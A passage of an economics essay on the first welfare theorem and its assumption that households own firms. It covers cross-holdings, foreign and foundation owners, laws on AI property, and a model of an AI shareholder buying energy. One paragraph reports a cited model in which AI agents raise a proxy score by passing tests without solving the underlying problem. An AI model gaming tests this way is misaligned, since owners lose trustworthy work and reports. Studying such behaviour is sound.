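# The Welfare Theorems and the Assumption That Households Own Firms

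## What the first welfare theorem assumes about who owns firms

The fundamental theorems of welfare economics are two mathematical results about competitive markets. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that no feasible change would make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off. The second starts with a given efficient outcome and derives prices and transfers of wealth that support it. Economists often treat the first theorem as a precise version of Adam Smith's suggestion that people who trade for their own benefit also promote the common good. Much of the case for leaving markets alone starts from this theorem, as does much of the case for intervening when one of its conditions fails.

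In this theory, firms produce goods and earn profits, which belong to their owners. Textbooks usually assume that the owners are households. A household is a person, or a family acting as one consumer, that owns resources and shares and buys goods for its own use. Under that assumption, whatever firms earn from their customers goes back to people, and an outcome is efficient if no person's wants can be better served except at another person's expense. The mathematics refers only to "consumers", however, and still holds if some of them are foundations, governments or machines. How much people can infer from the theorem about their own position therefore depends on who holds the shares.

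The modern form of the theorem dates from the early 1950s. Debreu (1983), in his Nobel lecture *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, traced the idea to Vilfredo Pareto, who at the turn of the twentieth century used calculus to describe an optimal state of an economy by means of prices. Proofs based on calculus needed assumptions that the theorem itself does not. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, identifies three: that utility functions are differentiable, that they are concave, and that every person consumes a positive amount of every good. Kenneth Arrow noticed that the last is false while listening to a talk about housing, since most people live in just one kind of house and consume nothing of the other kinds. He and Debreu independently found a proof, published in 1951, that needs none of these assumptions. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence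 of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, then proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under stated conditions, and economists now call the economy described in that paper the Arrow–Debreu model.

### Commodities, firms and owners

The model begins with a finite list of commodities. A commodity is a good or service for delivery at a particular place and date, so wheat in Chicago this June and wheat in Chicago next June are two commodities with separate prices. In 1953, Arrow also distinguished commodities by the event in which delivery takes place. An umbrella delivered if it rains is then a different commodity from an umbrella delivered if it stays dry. Each participant makes one plan that covers the whole future.

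The list p gives the price of each commodity. Firm j has a set Y_j of technically possible production plans. Each plan y_j gives an amount for every commodity, positive for outputs and negative for inputs. The plan's profit is p·y_j, the sum of each amount times its price. Because a plan covers every date, it includes the firm's investment, such as buying a machine now and selling its output later. The firm therefore retains nothing for later, and the whole profit goes to its owners. This is pure profit, the revenue that remains after the firm has paid the market price for every input, including capital.

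Consumer i starts with an endowment ω_i of commodities and also holds what Arrow and Debreu describe as a contractual claim to a share of each firm's profit. They used the letter α for this share. Many later authors write θ_ij for the fraction of firm j's profit that belongs to consumer i. No share is negative, and for each firm the shares of all the consumers sum to one. Consumer i therefore has an income of

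m_i = p·ω_i + Σ_j θ_ij (p·y_j).

The first term is the endowment's value at market prices, and the second is dividends. Labour can be counted in the endowment as hours that the consumer may sell or keep, although the 1954 paper treats hours worked as negative consumption.

A competitive equilibrium consists of prices p\*, a plan for every firm and a bundle of purchases for every consumer, such that:

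1. each firm's plan y_j\* earns at least as much profit at p\* as any other plan in Y_j;
2. each consumer's bundle x_i\* ranks at least as high, for that consumer, as any other bundle that costs no more than m_i;
3. consumers' total purchases of each commodity do not exceed the total endowment plus the firms' net output, and any commodity in surplus has a price of zero.

Economists usually state the second condition in terms of "utility". Arrow and Debreu use a "utility indicator function", which gives one bundle at least as high a number as another exactly when the consumer prefers the first bundle or is indifferent between them. The numbers represent only this ranking, so "better off" in the theorem means higher in one's own ranking. If a person cares only about food, the amount of food can serve as a utility function, and so can its square root or its cube. The number does not measure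 pleasure, health or wellbeing, and adding one consumer's number to another's has no meaning. A smoker who prefers cigarettes to vegetables gets a higher number with the cigarettes. Having a utility function does not require feelings, so a pension fund that chooses consistently among possible purchases has one too.

### A small economy with one firm

In a numerical example, people own 100 units of energy between them and want only food. The only firm can turn z units of energy into 10√z units of food. The price of energy is 1 and the price of food is p.

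The firm's profit is 10p√z − z. Using slightly more energy brings in extra revenue at a rate of 5p/√z per unit and costs 1 per unit, so the firm expands until the two are equal, which happens when

p = √z/5.

At that price, the firm's revenue is 10√z × √z/5 = 2z. Energy costs z, so profit is also z. Half of the revenue therefore pays for energy and half goes to the shareholders, whatever the scale of production and whoever owns the firm.

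Now suppose people own all the shares. They have no use for energy, so they sell all of it, and z = 100. The firm produces 10√100 = 100 units of food at a price of √100/5 = 2. It takes in 200, pays 100 for energy and makes a profit of 100. People receive 100 for their energy and 100 in dividends, and their income of 200 buys exactly the 100 units of food. We can see without any theorem that this is efficient, since 100 units of food is the most that 100 units of energy can yield, and people eat all of it.

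The outcome is efficient however people divide the claims among themselves. Suppose one person owns all the energy and another owns the whole firm. Prices and production stay the same, and each person has an income of 100 and eats 50 units of food. If a third person owns neither energy nor shares, that person eats nothing, but the outcome is still Pareto efficient because giving them food would leave someone else with less.

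The firm makes a profit because its returns diminish. Four times the energy gives only twice the food. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles the output, equilibrium profit must be zero. If any plan made a positive profit, doubling the plan would double the profit, so no plan would be the most profitable. Shares in such a firm are worth nothing, so it does not matter who holds them. Arrow and Debreu allow both cases. For diminishing returns they point to the standard justification, that the firm uses some private factor that nobody can buy on a market. A secret process or an unusually good organisation would be such a factor. The profit is in effect the income from that factor, and a share is a claim to that income.

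### The theorem and its proof

By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium in an economy with production and private shares is Pareto efficient if every consumer's preferences are locally nonsatiated. Local nonsatiation means that however much a consumer has, they would prefer some slightly different bundle.

The proof takes six lines and works by contradiction. Debreu called it one of the simplest in mathematical economics. Suppose that some feasible alternative, with purchases x_i and production plans y_j, leaves every consumer at least as well off as the equilibrium does and makes at least one better off. We value everything at the equilibrium prices p\* and write m_i for consumer i's equilibrium income.

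1. For a consumer who is better off under the alternative, p\*·x_i > m_i. The new bundle must cost more than the consumer's income, or the consumer would have bought it already.
2. For every other consumer, p\*·x_i ≥ m_i. A bundle that is merely as good as the old one cannot cost less than the consumer's income.
3. Adding up over all consumers gives Σ_i p\*·x_i > Σ_i m_i. The alternative bundles together cost more than everybody's income.
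4. Total income is Σ_i m_i = p\*·Σ_i ω_i + Σ_j p\*·y_j\*. It equals the value of all the endowments plus all the profits of all the firms.
5. Each firm already earns the highest profit it can at these prices, so Σ_j p\*·y_j\* ≥ Σ_j p\*·y_j. The alternative production plans earn no more than the equilibrium ones.
6. Lines 3 to 5 together show that the alternative purchases cost more than the endowments plus the alternative output are worth. But a feasible alternative hands out only what exists, so its purchases cannot be worth more than that. The alternative is therefore not feasible after all.

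In the small economy, 101 units of food would cost 202 at a price of 2, but people's income, the value of their endowment plus profit, is 200. No other production plan would raise their income above 200. When food costs 2, the profit from using z units of energy is 20√z − z, which is 99 at z = 81, peaks at 100 when z = 100, and is 99 at z = 121.

Ownership enters the proof at lines 2 and 4, and line 4 matters more here. The profit part of total income is Σ_i Σ_j θ_ij (p\*·y_j\*), a sum over every consumer's share of every firm. This equals the total profit of all firms only because the shares of each firm sum to one, so every unit of profit is income to a consumer on the list. Suppose that in the small economy the listed consumers held nine tenths of the shares and an owner not on the list held the rest. Listed incomes would total 190, while the energy and the profit together were worth 200.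 An alternative that gave the listed consumers goods worth 195 would cost more than their income and still be feasible, so the contradiction in line 6 would disappear.

If a firm's owner is missing from the theorem's list of households, an economist can always add that owner. But the theorem uses the list both to record who receives the profits and to define whose preferences count toward Pareto efficiency. Once the owner is on the list, a change that would help everyone else is not a Pareto improvement if it makes the owner worse off.

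Line 2 depends on owners spending what they receive. Suppose a bundle as good as the equilibrium one cost less than m_i. By local nonsatiation, there would be a better bundle close enough to it that the consumer could afford that one too, so the equilibrium bundle would not be the best affordable one, a contradiction. The same reasoning applied to the equilibrium bundle shows that the consumer spends all of m_i. Ordinary saving is consistent with this because, in a model with dated commodities, a person who saves for retirement is buying goods for delivery in thirty years. Arrow and Debreu note that the model covers the consumer's entire economic life. The problem would be an owner that left income unspent at every date.

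The 1954 paper assumes that no bundle is the best of all, and that mixing a little of a better bundle into a worse one always improves on the worse one. Together these assumptions imply local nonsatiation, which the paper does not assume directly, because the amount mixed in can be as small as one likes.

*First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a set of graduate lecture notes, gives an example in which local nonsatiation fails. Two people trade two goods. Person *a* gets a utility of 7 from every bundle. Person *b*'s utility is the amount of the first good times the amount of the second. Initially *a* owns two units of the first good and *b* owns two units of the second. With both prices at 1, there is an equilibrium in which each person has one unit of each good. Giving all the goods to *b* would raise *b*'s utility from 1 to 4 and leave *a*'s at 7, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. Person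 *a* spends all of their income, but Line 2 fails because the empty bundle, which costs nothing, is as good for *a* as the bundle that costs 2. Local nonsatiation therefore excludes owners whose purchases do them no good, as well as owners who leave money unspent.

Both steps are easy to locate in a computer-checked version of the theorem, because a formal proof must state every premise it uses. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Arrow-Debreu model* gives such a proof for an economy with privately owned firms. Its premise about shares, named "firms_comp_owned" (firms completely owned), is that they sum to one; they need not be positive. A separate lemma shows that a locally nonsatiated owner uses the entire budget. The owners are the members of a finite, non-empty set named "agents", and each has a ranking of bundles that a utility function represents. No premise concerns labour, bodily needs or anything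 else specific to human beings.

The theorem also rests on conditions that have little to do with ownership. Firms and consumers must take prices as given, since a firm that could raise its price by selling less would no longer choose the plan that line 5 requires. Markets must be complete, with a price for every commodity at every date and in every event that matters to anyone. Geanakoplos explains that when some of these markets are missing, equilibria typically fail even a weaker test of efficiency, because people could have traded the existing securities differently and all been better off. Finally, nobody's consumption or production may affect anyone else except through prices. The lecture notes *First Welfare Theorem* illustrate this last condition with a variant of the two-person example, in which the first person cares about both goods as the second does but also suffers from the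 second person's consumption of the first good. One unit of each good for each person is again an equilibrium. But if the sufferer received a quarter of a unit of the first good in return for a third of a unit of the second, the other person would be exactly as well off and the sufferer slightly better off. Arrow showed in 1969 that such losses can also be attributed to missing markets, since the example has no market in which the sufferer can pay the other person to consume less of the first good.

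The theorem does not require every consumer to have something to sell. It applies to an equilibrium once there is one, but proving that one exists takes stronger assumptions. Arrow and Debreu's first existence theorem requires every consumer to begin with some of every commodity to spare, a condition they call clearly unrealistic. In place of that condition, their second theorem requires only that each consumer can supply some type of labour that is always productive. Both conditions ensure that each consumer has an asset or a service that commands a positive price. The six lines above contain no such requirement, which is why the person with neither energy nor shares could go hungry in an efficient economy.

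### Who the consumers are

Nothing so far has required the owners to be human, and Arrow and Debreu's original paper did not require it either. The demand side of their model consists of "consumption units", which are "typically families or individuals but including also institutional consumers". They do not say which institutions they mean. A few lines later they call the same unit "the ith individual", and they refer to it as "he" when discussing how much labour it can supply. Their introduction also defines Pareto optimality in terms of individuals. A reader who starts with this paper could easily conclude that the theorem is about people, which would have done little harm for most purposes in 1954.

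Their formal assumptions are sparser. A consumption unit has a set of possible bundles that is closed, convex and bounded from below, a continuous ranking of those bundles with the properties described above, an endowment, and profit shares. In the commentary, they add that nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day and that the set leaves out bundles too small to keep someone alive. These remarks make the assumptions plausible for people, but an institution that met the assumptions for some other reason would fit the model just as well.

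Even "labour" in the second existence theorem is partly a label for commodities with two properties: no firm can produce them, and having more of any one of them always allows more output of something every consumer wants. Arrow and Debreu interpret these commodities as types of labour. Energy in the small economy has both properties, since the firm cannot make it and more of it always yields more food. It can therefore take the place of labour in the theorem, although no one in that economy works.

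Debreu later defended this method in general terms. The theorist chooses primitive concepts, makes assumptions about them and reasons mathematically, in his words, "disconnected from any intended interpretation of the primitive concepts". For a consumer, the primitive concepts are a set of possible bundles and a preference relation that can compare any two of them consistently. Debreu saw this separation from interpretation as an advantage because a new interpretation can answer new questions immediately. His example was Arrow's treatment of uncertainty. Once the definition of a commodity includes the event in which it is delivered, all the results about a world of certainty apply to an uncertain one, with no change in the form of the model.

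One may reinterpret the word "consumer" by the same rule, because human ownership of firms is an interpretation of the Arrow–Debreu model, not one of its axioms. But adding a new kind of owner to the list of consumers changes whose wants the theorem concerns, whereas adding the weather to the description of an umbrella does not. The proof remains valid, but "no one can be made better off without making someone worse off" now covers the new owner too. In the small economy, where people were the only consumers, efficiency meant that they ate all the food their energy could produce. If another owner takes over the shares, half of the firm's revenue goes to that owner, whose purchases then have the same standing in the definition of efficiency as people's food.

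## Shares held by companies, foreigners and foundations

Other companies, foreign investors, foundations and governments own many of the shares in real companies. Some of these owners only pass profit on. A holding company that pays all its income to its own shareholders buys nothing for itself, so an economist can leave it off the theorem's list of consumers if its income is traced to the people who ultimately receive it. But a foundation that spends its dividends on laboratory equipment belongs on the list because it buys goods itself.

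### Tracing profit through companies

In the small economy with one firm, suppose that a holding company owns the firm and people own the holding company. The firm pays its profit of 100 to the holding company, which pays it all to people. They still have an income of 200 and eat all 100 units of food. The arithmetic is less obvious when companies own shares in one another, because part of what a firm pays out then comes back to it as a dividend.

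Write π_i for the profit that firm i makes from its own production, C_ij for the fraction of firm j's shares that firm i holds, and H_kj for the fraction that household k holds. Assume for now that only firms and households hold shares, and that every firm pays out everything it receives. Let V_i be the total that firm i has to pay out. It consists of the firm's own profit and its dividends from other firms:

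V_i = π_i + Σ_j C_ij V_j.

For all firms together this is V = π + CV, or (I − C)V = π, where I is the identity matrix. Solving for V gives

V = (I − C)⁻¹π.

Household k receives the fraction H_kj of whatever firm j pays out, so the households' dividends are

HV = H(I − C)⁻¹π.

These dividends add up to the firms' total profit, eπ, where e is a row of ones of whatever length the sum needs. The shares in each firm sum to one, so eH + eC = e, and therefore eH = e(I − C). The households' total is then eH(I − C)⁻¹π = eπ.

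For example, firm A earns 100 from its own production. Households own 60% of it and firm B owns 40%. Firm B earns 60, and households and firm A own half of it each. The two equations are

V_A = 100 + 0.5V_B

V_B = 60 + 0.4V_A.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V_A = 130 + 0.2V_A, so A is worth 162.5 and B is worth 125. Households receive 97.5 from A and 62.5 from B, for a total of 160, which is what the two firms earned. The firms' values add up to 287.5 because the 127.5 that they pay each other counts twice. Using that sum to measure households' wealth would overstate it by about 80%.

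We get the same result by following A's own profit of 100 step by step. A pays 60 to its household shareholders and 40 to B. B pays 20 of that to its household shareholders and 20 back to A. The cycle then repeats with 20, then with 4, and so on. In the end, A's household shareholders receive 75 of the 100 and B's receive 25.

These are the profit shares that Arrow and Debreu's model requires. If one group of people holds the 60% of A and another holds the 50% of B, the first group has a claim to 75% of A's own profit and 37.5% of B's, and the second has a claim to 25% of A's and 62.5% of B's. No share is negative and the shares of each firm's profit sum to one, so the theorem applies to an economy where people are the only consumers and there are no cross-holdings.

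Economists who study financial crises use the same arithmetic. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) models how one organisation's failure spreads to others with a financial stake in it. In an example from its *Online Appendix* (2014), two organisations each own half of the other. Outside investors in the first hold only half of its shares but have a claim to two thirds of the value of its assets and one third of the value of the other's.

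### Companies that own themselves

If A and B buy each other's remaining shares from households, each owns the whole of the other. The equations become V_A = 100 + V_B and V_B = 60 + V_A. Substituting the second into the first gives V_A = 160 + V_A, which has no solution. Whatever A pays out goes to B, which adds its own 60 and pays everything back to A, so no household ever receives the profit of 160.

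The change is abrupt. If each firm owned 99% of the other and households owned the last 1%, A would be worth about 8,010 and B about 7,990. Households would receive 1% of the combined 16,000, which is again 160. In general, the inverse (I − C)⁻¹ exists exactly when a chain of shareholdings leads from every firm to some household. A single share at each link is enough, provided that firms pay out what they receive.

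Without such a chain, the proof of the welfare theorem fails at the step that counts all profit as some consumer's income. An economy in which 160 of income reaches nobody raises the same question as one in which a shareholder never spends, namely whether markets can clear.

Legal scholars have asked whether a company could get into this position. Iwai (1999), in *Persons, Things and Corporations*, starts from the fact that the law treats a corporation both as a person, which owns factories and signs contracts in its own name, and as a thing, which shareholders own. As a person, it can own other corporations. Since New Jersey legalised holding companies in 1889, this has allowed long pyramids of companies, usually with a human or a family at the top. But a corporation could in principle also hold a majority of its own shares, and then no human would control it.

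As Iwai notes, many countries restricted companies from buying back their own shares, and shares that a company did buy back generally lost their votes. Two companies could avoid these rules by each holding a majority of the other. Some countries limited cross-holdings too, and Japanese law allowed a bank to own no more than 5% of another domestic company. Iwai points out that twelve companies could stay within a 5% limit and still control one another if each held 5% of every other, because eleven such holdings make 55%. With fifty-two companies, holdings of 1% are enough. Iwai concludes that it is practically impossible to stop corporations from becoming their own owners if they wish to. Iwai described the law as it stood in the 1990s, but the arithmetic works for any percentage cap if the group is large enough.

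Iwai's companies escape human control, but their profit can still reach people. In the group of twelve, outsiders hold 45% of each company. If each company earns 100, its value is V = 100 + 0.55V, or about 222, and the outsiders' 45% is worth 100. Households would therefore receive the entire profit if the companies paid it out, but that decision belongs to the companies' managers, who answer only to one another. The Arrow–Debreu model excludes this conflict by assuming that firms maximise profit and pay it out.

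A thought experiment by Meir Dan-Cohen (1986), retold in Reyes's *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), removes the outside shareholders as well. An entrepreneur founds a corporation to make widgets. It sells shares to the public and comes under the control of professional managers. Then it buys back all its shares, dismisses all its employees and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that the corporation's legal position would hardly change, since it could still enforce its contracts and property rights and would still have to meet its obligations.

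Dan-Cohen called such a company ownerless, while Iwai argues that it owns itself and is therefore the most complete legal person a corporation can be. The welfare theorem does not depend on which description is better, because a legal owner counts as a consumer only if it spends its income according to some consistent ranking of what it can buy. The Personless Corporation gave money to local charities and supported political candidates, so some of its profit did reach people, but they had no claim to it and received it only because the computers chose to pay.

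### Foreign owners

Foreign shareholders are usually people, or companies and funds that pay people. The first welfare theorem applies to foreign consumers as it does to domestic ones, so if the model includes everyone in the world, a competitive equilibrium is efficient for the world as a whole. National governments and their voters, however, usually care about only some of those people.

Suppose the firm in the small economy belongs to foreigners who want food. This example leaves out what they paid for the shares. Energy and food have the same prices as before, and the firm still makes 100 units of food. The residents earn 100 from their energy and buy 50 units. The foreigners receive the profit of 100 and buy the other 50. The country produces income of 200, of which its residents receive half.

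A reform that raises a country's total income can then make its residents poorer. Suppose the country was closed to trade in goods and now opens to a world market where a unit of food costs 3 units of energy instead of 2. The firm maximizes its profit by using 225 units of energy, 125 of them imported, to make 150 units of food. Its profit rises from 100 to 225 units of energy, which buys 75 units of food. The residents still have 100 units of energy to sell, but these now buy only 33.3 units of food.

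| Units of food | Closed economy | Open economy |
|---|---|---|
| Total income of residents and shareholders | 100 | 108.3 |
| Residents, if they own the firm | 100 | 108.3 |
| Residents, if foreigners own the firm | 50 | 33.3 |
| Foreign shareholders, if they own the firm | 50 | 75 |

If the residents own the firm, they gain more in dividends than they lose as buyers of food, which is the usual argument for free trade. If foreigners own it, the residents lose 16.7 units and the foreigners gain 25. The foreigners could compensate the residents and still gain, but the market does not require them to. In this example, opening to trade benefits the residents as a group only if they own more than two thirds of the firm.

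*National Welfare in an Open Economy in the Presence of Foreign-owned Factors of Production* (Bhagwati and Brecher, 1980) identified this possibility and derived the condition under which it occurs. Changes in trade policy redistribute income between domestic and foreign-owned factors of production, and the redistribution can outweigh the gain in total income. Foreigners in that paper own factors of production, while those in the small economy own shares, but the difference is slight because a share is in effect a claim to the income from a firm's private factor. *Foreign Ownership and the Theory of Trade and Welfare* (Brecher and Bhagwati, 1981) then reworked several standard results of trade theory, distinguishing national income from the total income produced in the country.

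New foreign investment can have a similar effect. In *Foreign Capital Inflow, Technology Transfer, and National Income*, Chaudhuri considers a small country with full employment, an export industry and a protected industry that competes with imports. Chaudhuri shows that extra foreign capital in the export industry can reduce national welfare if it brings technology that lets the industry produce the same output with less labour. Earlier work had found that such capital could not reduce welfare in this setting.

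Ireland has so many foreign multinationals that its statisticians publish a separate measure of income for the country's own economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the income produced in Ireland, whoever receives it. Gross national income (GNI) leaves out the net income that goes abroad, including multinationals' profits. Modified GNI also leaves out three items that have little to do with Irish living standards. *GNI\*, and De-Globalised Results*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, puts GDP for 2025 at €602.4 billion and modified GNI at €334.0 billion. Modified GNI was 55.4% of GDP, down from 57.2% in 2024.

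Foreign owners' profit accounts for only part of the €268 billion gap. About €172 billion is the difference between GDP and ordinary GNI, and the other €96 billion is the three adjustments. Two of them, €69.4 billion for intellectual property and imported research and €10.3 billion for leased aircraft, are depreciation, which is a cost rather than a profit. The third, €16.3 billion, is the income of companies that have moved their legal headquarters to Ireland.

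Growth in 2025 shows the effect of ownership more directly. GDP grew by 8.0% after inflation, and the CSO (2026) attributed this to the sectors that multinationals dominate, which expanded by 14.5% while domestic sectors grew by 2.2%. At current prices, GDP rose by about €40 billion and GNI by less than €2 billion, so nearly all the extra income went abroad. Modified GNI still grew by 4.7% after inflation, and the multinationals pay wages and taxes in Ireland, so these figures do not mean that they made Irish residents poorer. But an economist who judged the residents' gains by GDP would have overestimated them.

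### Foundations and state funds

The tracing formula follows profit from one shareholder to the next, but a foundation has no shareholders. Its rules and the people who run it determine where the dividends it receives go next.

Some funds pay people directly. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. For the welfare theorem, a fund that paid out everything this way would be equivalent to a holding company whose shareholders were the residents. Suppose such a fund owned the firm in the small economy and paid three people equally, one of whom owned all the energy. The energy owner would have an income of 133.3 and eat 66.7 units of food. The other two would have 33.3 each and eat 16.7 units each. The outcome would still be efficient, and nobody would go hungry, whereas the person without energy or shares did when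 a private shareholder owned the firm.

Other state funds, such as Norway's oil fund, pay into the government's budget. If the government uses the money to lower taxes, the profit reaches people as income they can spend as they choose. If it buys roads or weapons, the state is the final buyer, and anyone applying the theorem has to include the state's preferences or treat its purchases as fixed. Norway's fund also invests abroad, where it is a foreign shareholder in companies that local people work for and buy from.

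The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, is a large shareholder that spends on its own purposes. It has held about 26% of the company's shares since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and it will receive more if the company's valuation reaches a set milestone. *Built to benefit everyone*, by OpenAI's board chair, Taylor, valued the stake at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and said it will fund philanthropic work. The Foundation plans a $25 billion fund for medical research and AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

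Suppose a foundation owned 26% of the firm in the small economy and people owned the rest. The foundation would receive 26 of the profit, enough to buy 13 units of food, and people could buy the other 87. People would eat all 100 units if the foundation gave its food to people who had none, but only 87 if it fed the food to laboratory animals. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient if the foundation is counted as a consumer.

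The research might be worth far more to people than 13 units of food, or it might be worth less. We cannot tell which from market prices, because the future patients do not pay for the research. The theorem's condition that people affect each other only through prices fails when one consumer's purchases benefit others who do not pay. Charity can break this condition even when everyone has the same aim. If two foundations both want the hungry to eat, each gift also serves the other foundation's purpose, so both may give less than they would under a binding agreement.

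### What the law lets an AI system own

Human beings and legal persons, such as companies, foundations and states, can generally own shares. An AI system is ordinarily neither, so it cannot hold shares in its own name. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho enacted a law in 2022 that denies AI systems legal personhood, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. The article criticises such laws as premature because they close the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues.

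Some newer bills deal with property directly. Didonna (2026) reported in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, after a committee hearing in March, that Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would bar AI systems from owning any property, including real estate, intellectual property and digital assets. The bill would also bar them from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. In Ohio, *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit them from obtaining legal personhood.

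A ban on AI ownership does not by itself stop a company from owning property while software makes its decisions. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Organizations* that business law already makes it possible to give software legal personhood or a very close substitute, so that it could make contracts and own property. The method uses a limited liability company, a common form of business whose owners are called "members". According to Häusermann's summary of the argument in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, some US states would allow such a company to exist permanently with no members. The company would own the AI system that runs it. Missouri's proposed ban on AI managers would obstruct this arrangement, at least for companies under that state's law, but it would not require them to have human owners.

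Argentina's government has proposed going much further. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the company law of 1972 and create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could run and which would need no human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) notes that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would remove the clearly accountable human that company law is meant to provide. President Javier Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate than software operating outside any category.

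The government has since retreated on accountability. In August 2026 Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). That person could be a human or another legal person, and the final wording was still under discussion. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' criticism of it.

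The change Bullrich announced concerns who answers for a company's debts and decisions, but does not determine who receives its profit. A company could have a human representative, a human compliance officer and no human shareholder, and its dividends would go wherever its software sent them. If the software used the money to buy electricity and computer chips for its own purposes, the company would be a consumer in Arrow and Debreu's sense.

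## An AI shareholder that buys goods for its own use

Economists ordinarily treat the electricity that runs a machine as a cost of production. If the machine helps bake bread, the people who buy the bread pay for the electricity through its price. An AI system that spent its own dividends on electricity would be a final buyer, like a family buying bread. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, proposed a model that describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both supply services to production, both absorb spending that maintains or multiplies them, and their combined spending equals the economy's output. As Korinek puts it in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity." The model does not require the machines to be conscious.

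Suppose an AI holds shares, perhaps through a company with no members. It owns nothing else, takes prices as given and spends all its dividends on things for its own use. Its "wants" are only a ranking of bundles, as for any consumer in the theorem. How it acquired the shares affects whether people lost anything when it did so, but not the results below.

### Why shareholders with different goals want the same profit

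In a competitive market, a firm with an AI owner behaves the same way as a firm with human owners. A shareholder with a fraction θ of a firm receives θ times its profit and can buy any bundle that this income covers. If the firm switches to a more profitable plan while prices stay the same, the shareholder can afford everything it could before, and more. This is true whether the shareholder wants food, energy or paperclips, so shareholders who want different goods will agree on the most profitable plan.

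In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) worked through the argument for a landowner who can use a piece of land for mining, farming or forestry. The mine yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, and runs out after ten years. The farm yields $450 a year forever. The forest yields nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and then $500 every year after that. At an interest rate of 5%, the mine is worth $9,110 today, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820.

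An owner who wants a steady income does better with the mine than with the farm. By lending out part of the mine's early income, this owner can have $455.50 a year forever, which is $5.50 more than the farm would pay. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of income can also reproduce it with the mine, and receive $516 a year at the end instead of $500. If the interest rate were 4.5%, the farm would be worth the most, and at 4% the forest would be. The best production choice thus depends on the interest rate but not on the owner's wishes about consumption, a result economists call Fisher's separation theorem.

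In the small economy, an AI that wants energy gets the most by letting the firm use energy, sell food and pay dividends. When food costs 2, cutting the firm's energy use from 100 units to 81 lowers its profit from 100 to 99, so an AI that owned the whole firm could buy one less unit of energy.

The firm's conduct is therefore no evidence of who benefits from it. Suppose the AI wanted food instead, perhaps to ferment into fuel. The firm's accounts would be identical to those it had when people owned all of it, but people would get only 50 units of food and the AI the other 50.

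An AI shareholder differs from an AI that works for human owners and misuses their property. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which people own the firms and delegate computing capacity to AI agents. An agent cares about profit but also about a "proxy score", which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Capacity diverted to the score earns the owners nothing, so the firm falls short of maximum profit and its owners have at least one sign of misuse to look for. An AI shareholder has the same interest in profit as any human shareholder, and it spends its income only after the firm has paid out.

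The separation argument requires that shareholders cannot influence prices. Vravosinos's *Corporate control under common ownership*, citing Hart (1979), calls perfect competition crucial for shareholders to agree on profit maximisation. Without it, for instance, a manager who serves shareholders with stakes in competing firms will not maximise one firm's profit at the others' expense.

The single price-taking firm in the small economy can stand for a hundred competing firms that each turn z units of energy into √z units of food, because together they would produce the same amounts. If one AI owned all hundred and ran them as a monopoly, people would do far worse than in any case below. They have no use for energy, so they would sell all of it for whatever food they could get. What the firms did would then depend on what the owner wanted. An AI that wanted energy could give people a tiny amount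 of food and keep nearly all 100 units of energy, and the firms would almost stop producing. A monopolist that wanted food, human or not, would run the firms at full capacity and keep nearly all the output.

Missing markets can also divide shareholders, according to *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara 2025), a survey of fifty years of research. If no market puts a price on a firm's output in some future event, nobody can calculate the profit of a plan that would change that output, so each shareholder values the plan by its own needs. An AI that needed power in heatwaves and a person who needed food after droughts could hold equal shares in a firm and disagree about what it should make. Fisher pointed out a simpler failure, in which the owner of a young forest who cannot borrow against it may have to starve or give up some of the land, however valuable the timber will be. A shareholder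 who lives next to the firm's chimney may prefer cleaner air to a higher dividend. The rest of this section assumes complete, competitive markets and an owner that cares only about what it can buy.

### The small economy with an AI that wants energy

Let the AI hold the fraction θ of the firm's shares. People hold the rest, along with all 100 units of energy. Energy still costs 1, and the firm's profit still equals z, the amount of energy it uses. The AI therefore receives θz and buys θz units of energy. People sell all their energy, so the firm's use and the AI's purchases must add up to 100:

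z + θz = 100, which gives z = 100/(1 + θ).

The firm makes 10√z units of food, or 100/√(1 + θ), and people eat all of it. The last column of the table shows how much food people would get if the AI bought food instead. The firm would then use all 100 units of energy and food would cost 2, so the AI would buy 50θ units and leave people with 100 − 50θ.

| AI's share θ | Energy used by the firm | Energy bought by the AI | Price of food | People's food, if the AI wants energy | People's food, if the AI wants food |
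|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 1.79 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1.63 | 81.6 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.41 | 70.7 | 50 |

(The amounts of energy and the prices are for the AI that wants energy.)

When this AI owns all the shares, it ends up with half of the energy, but people lose less than a third of their food. The firm has diminishing returns, so the units of energy it gives up are the ones that would have added least to output.

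### Efficiency when the AI counts

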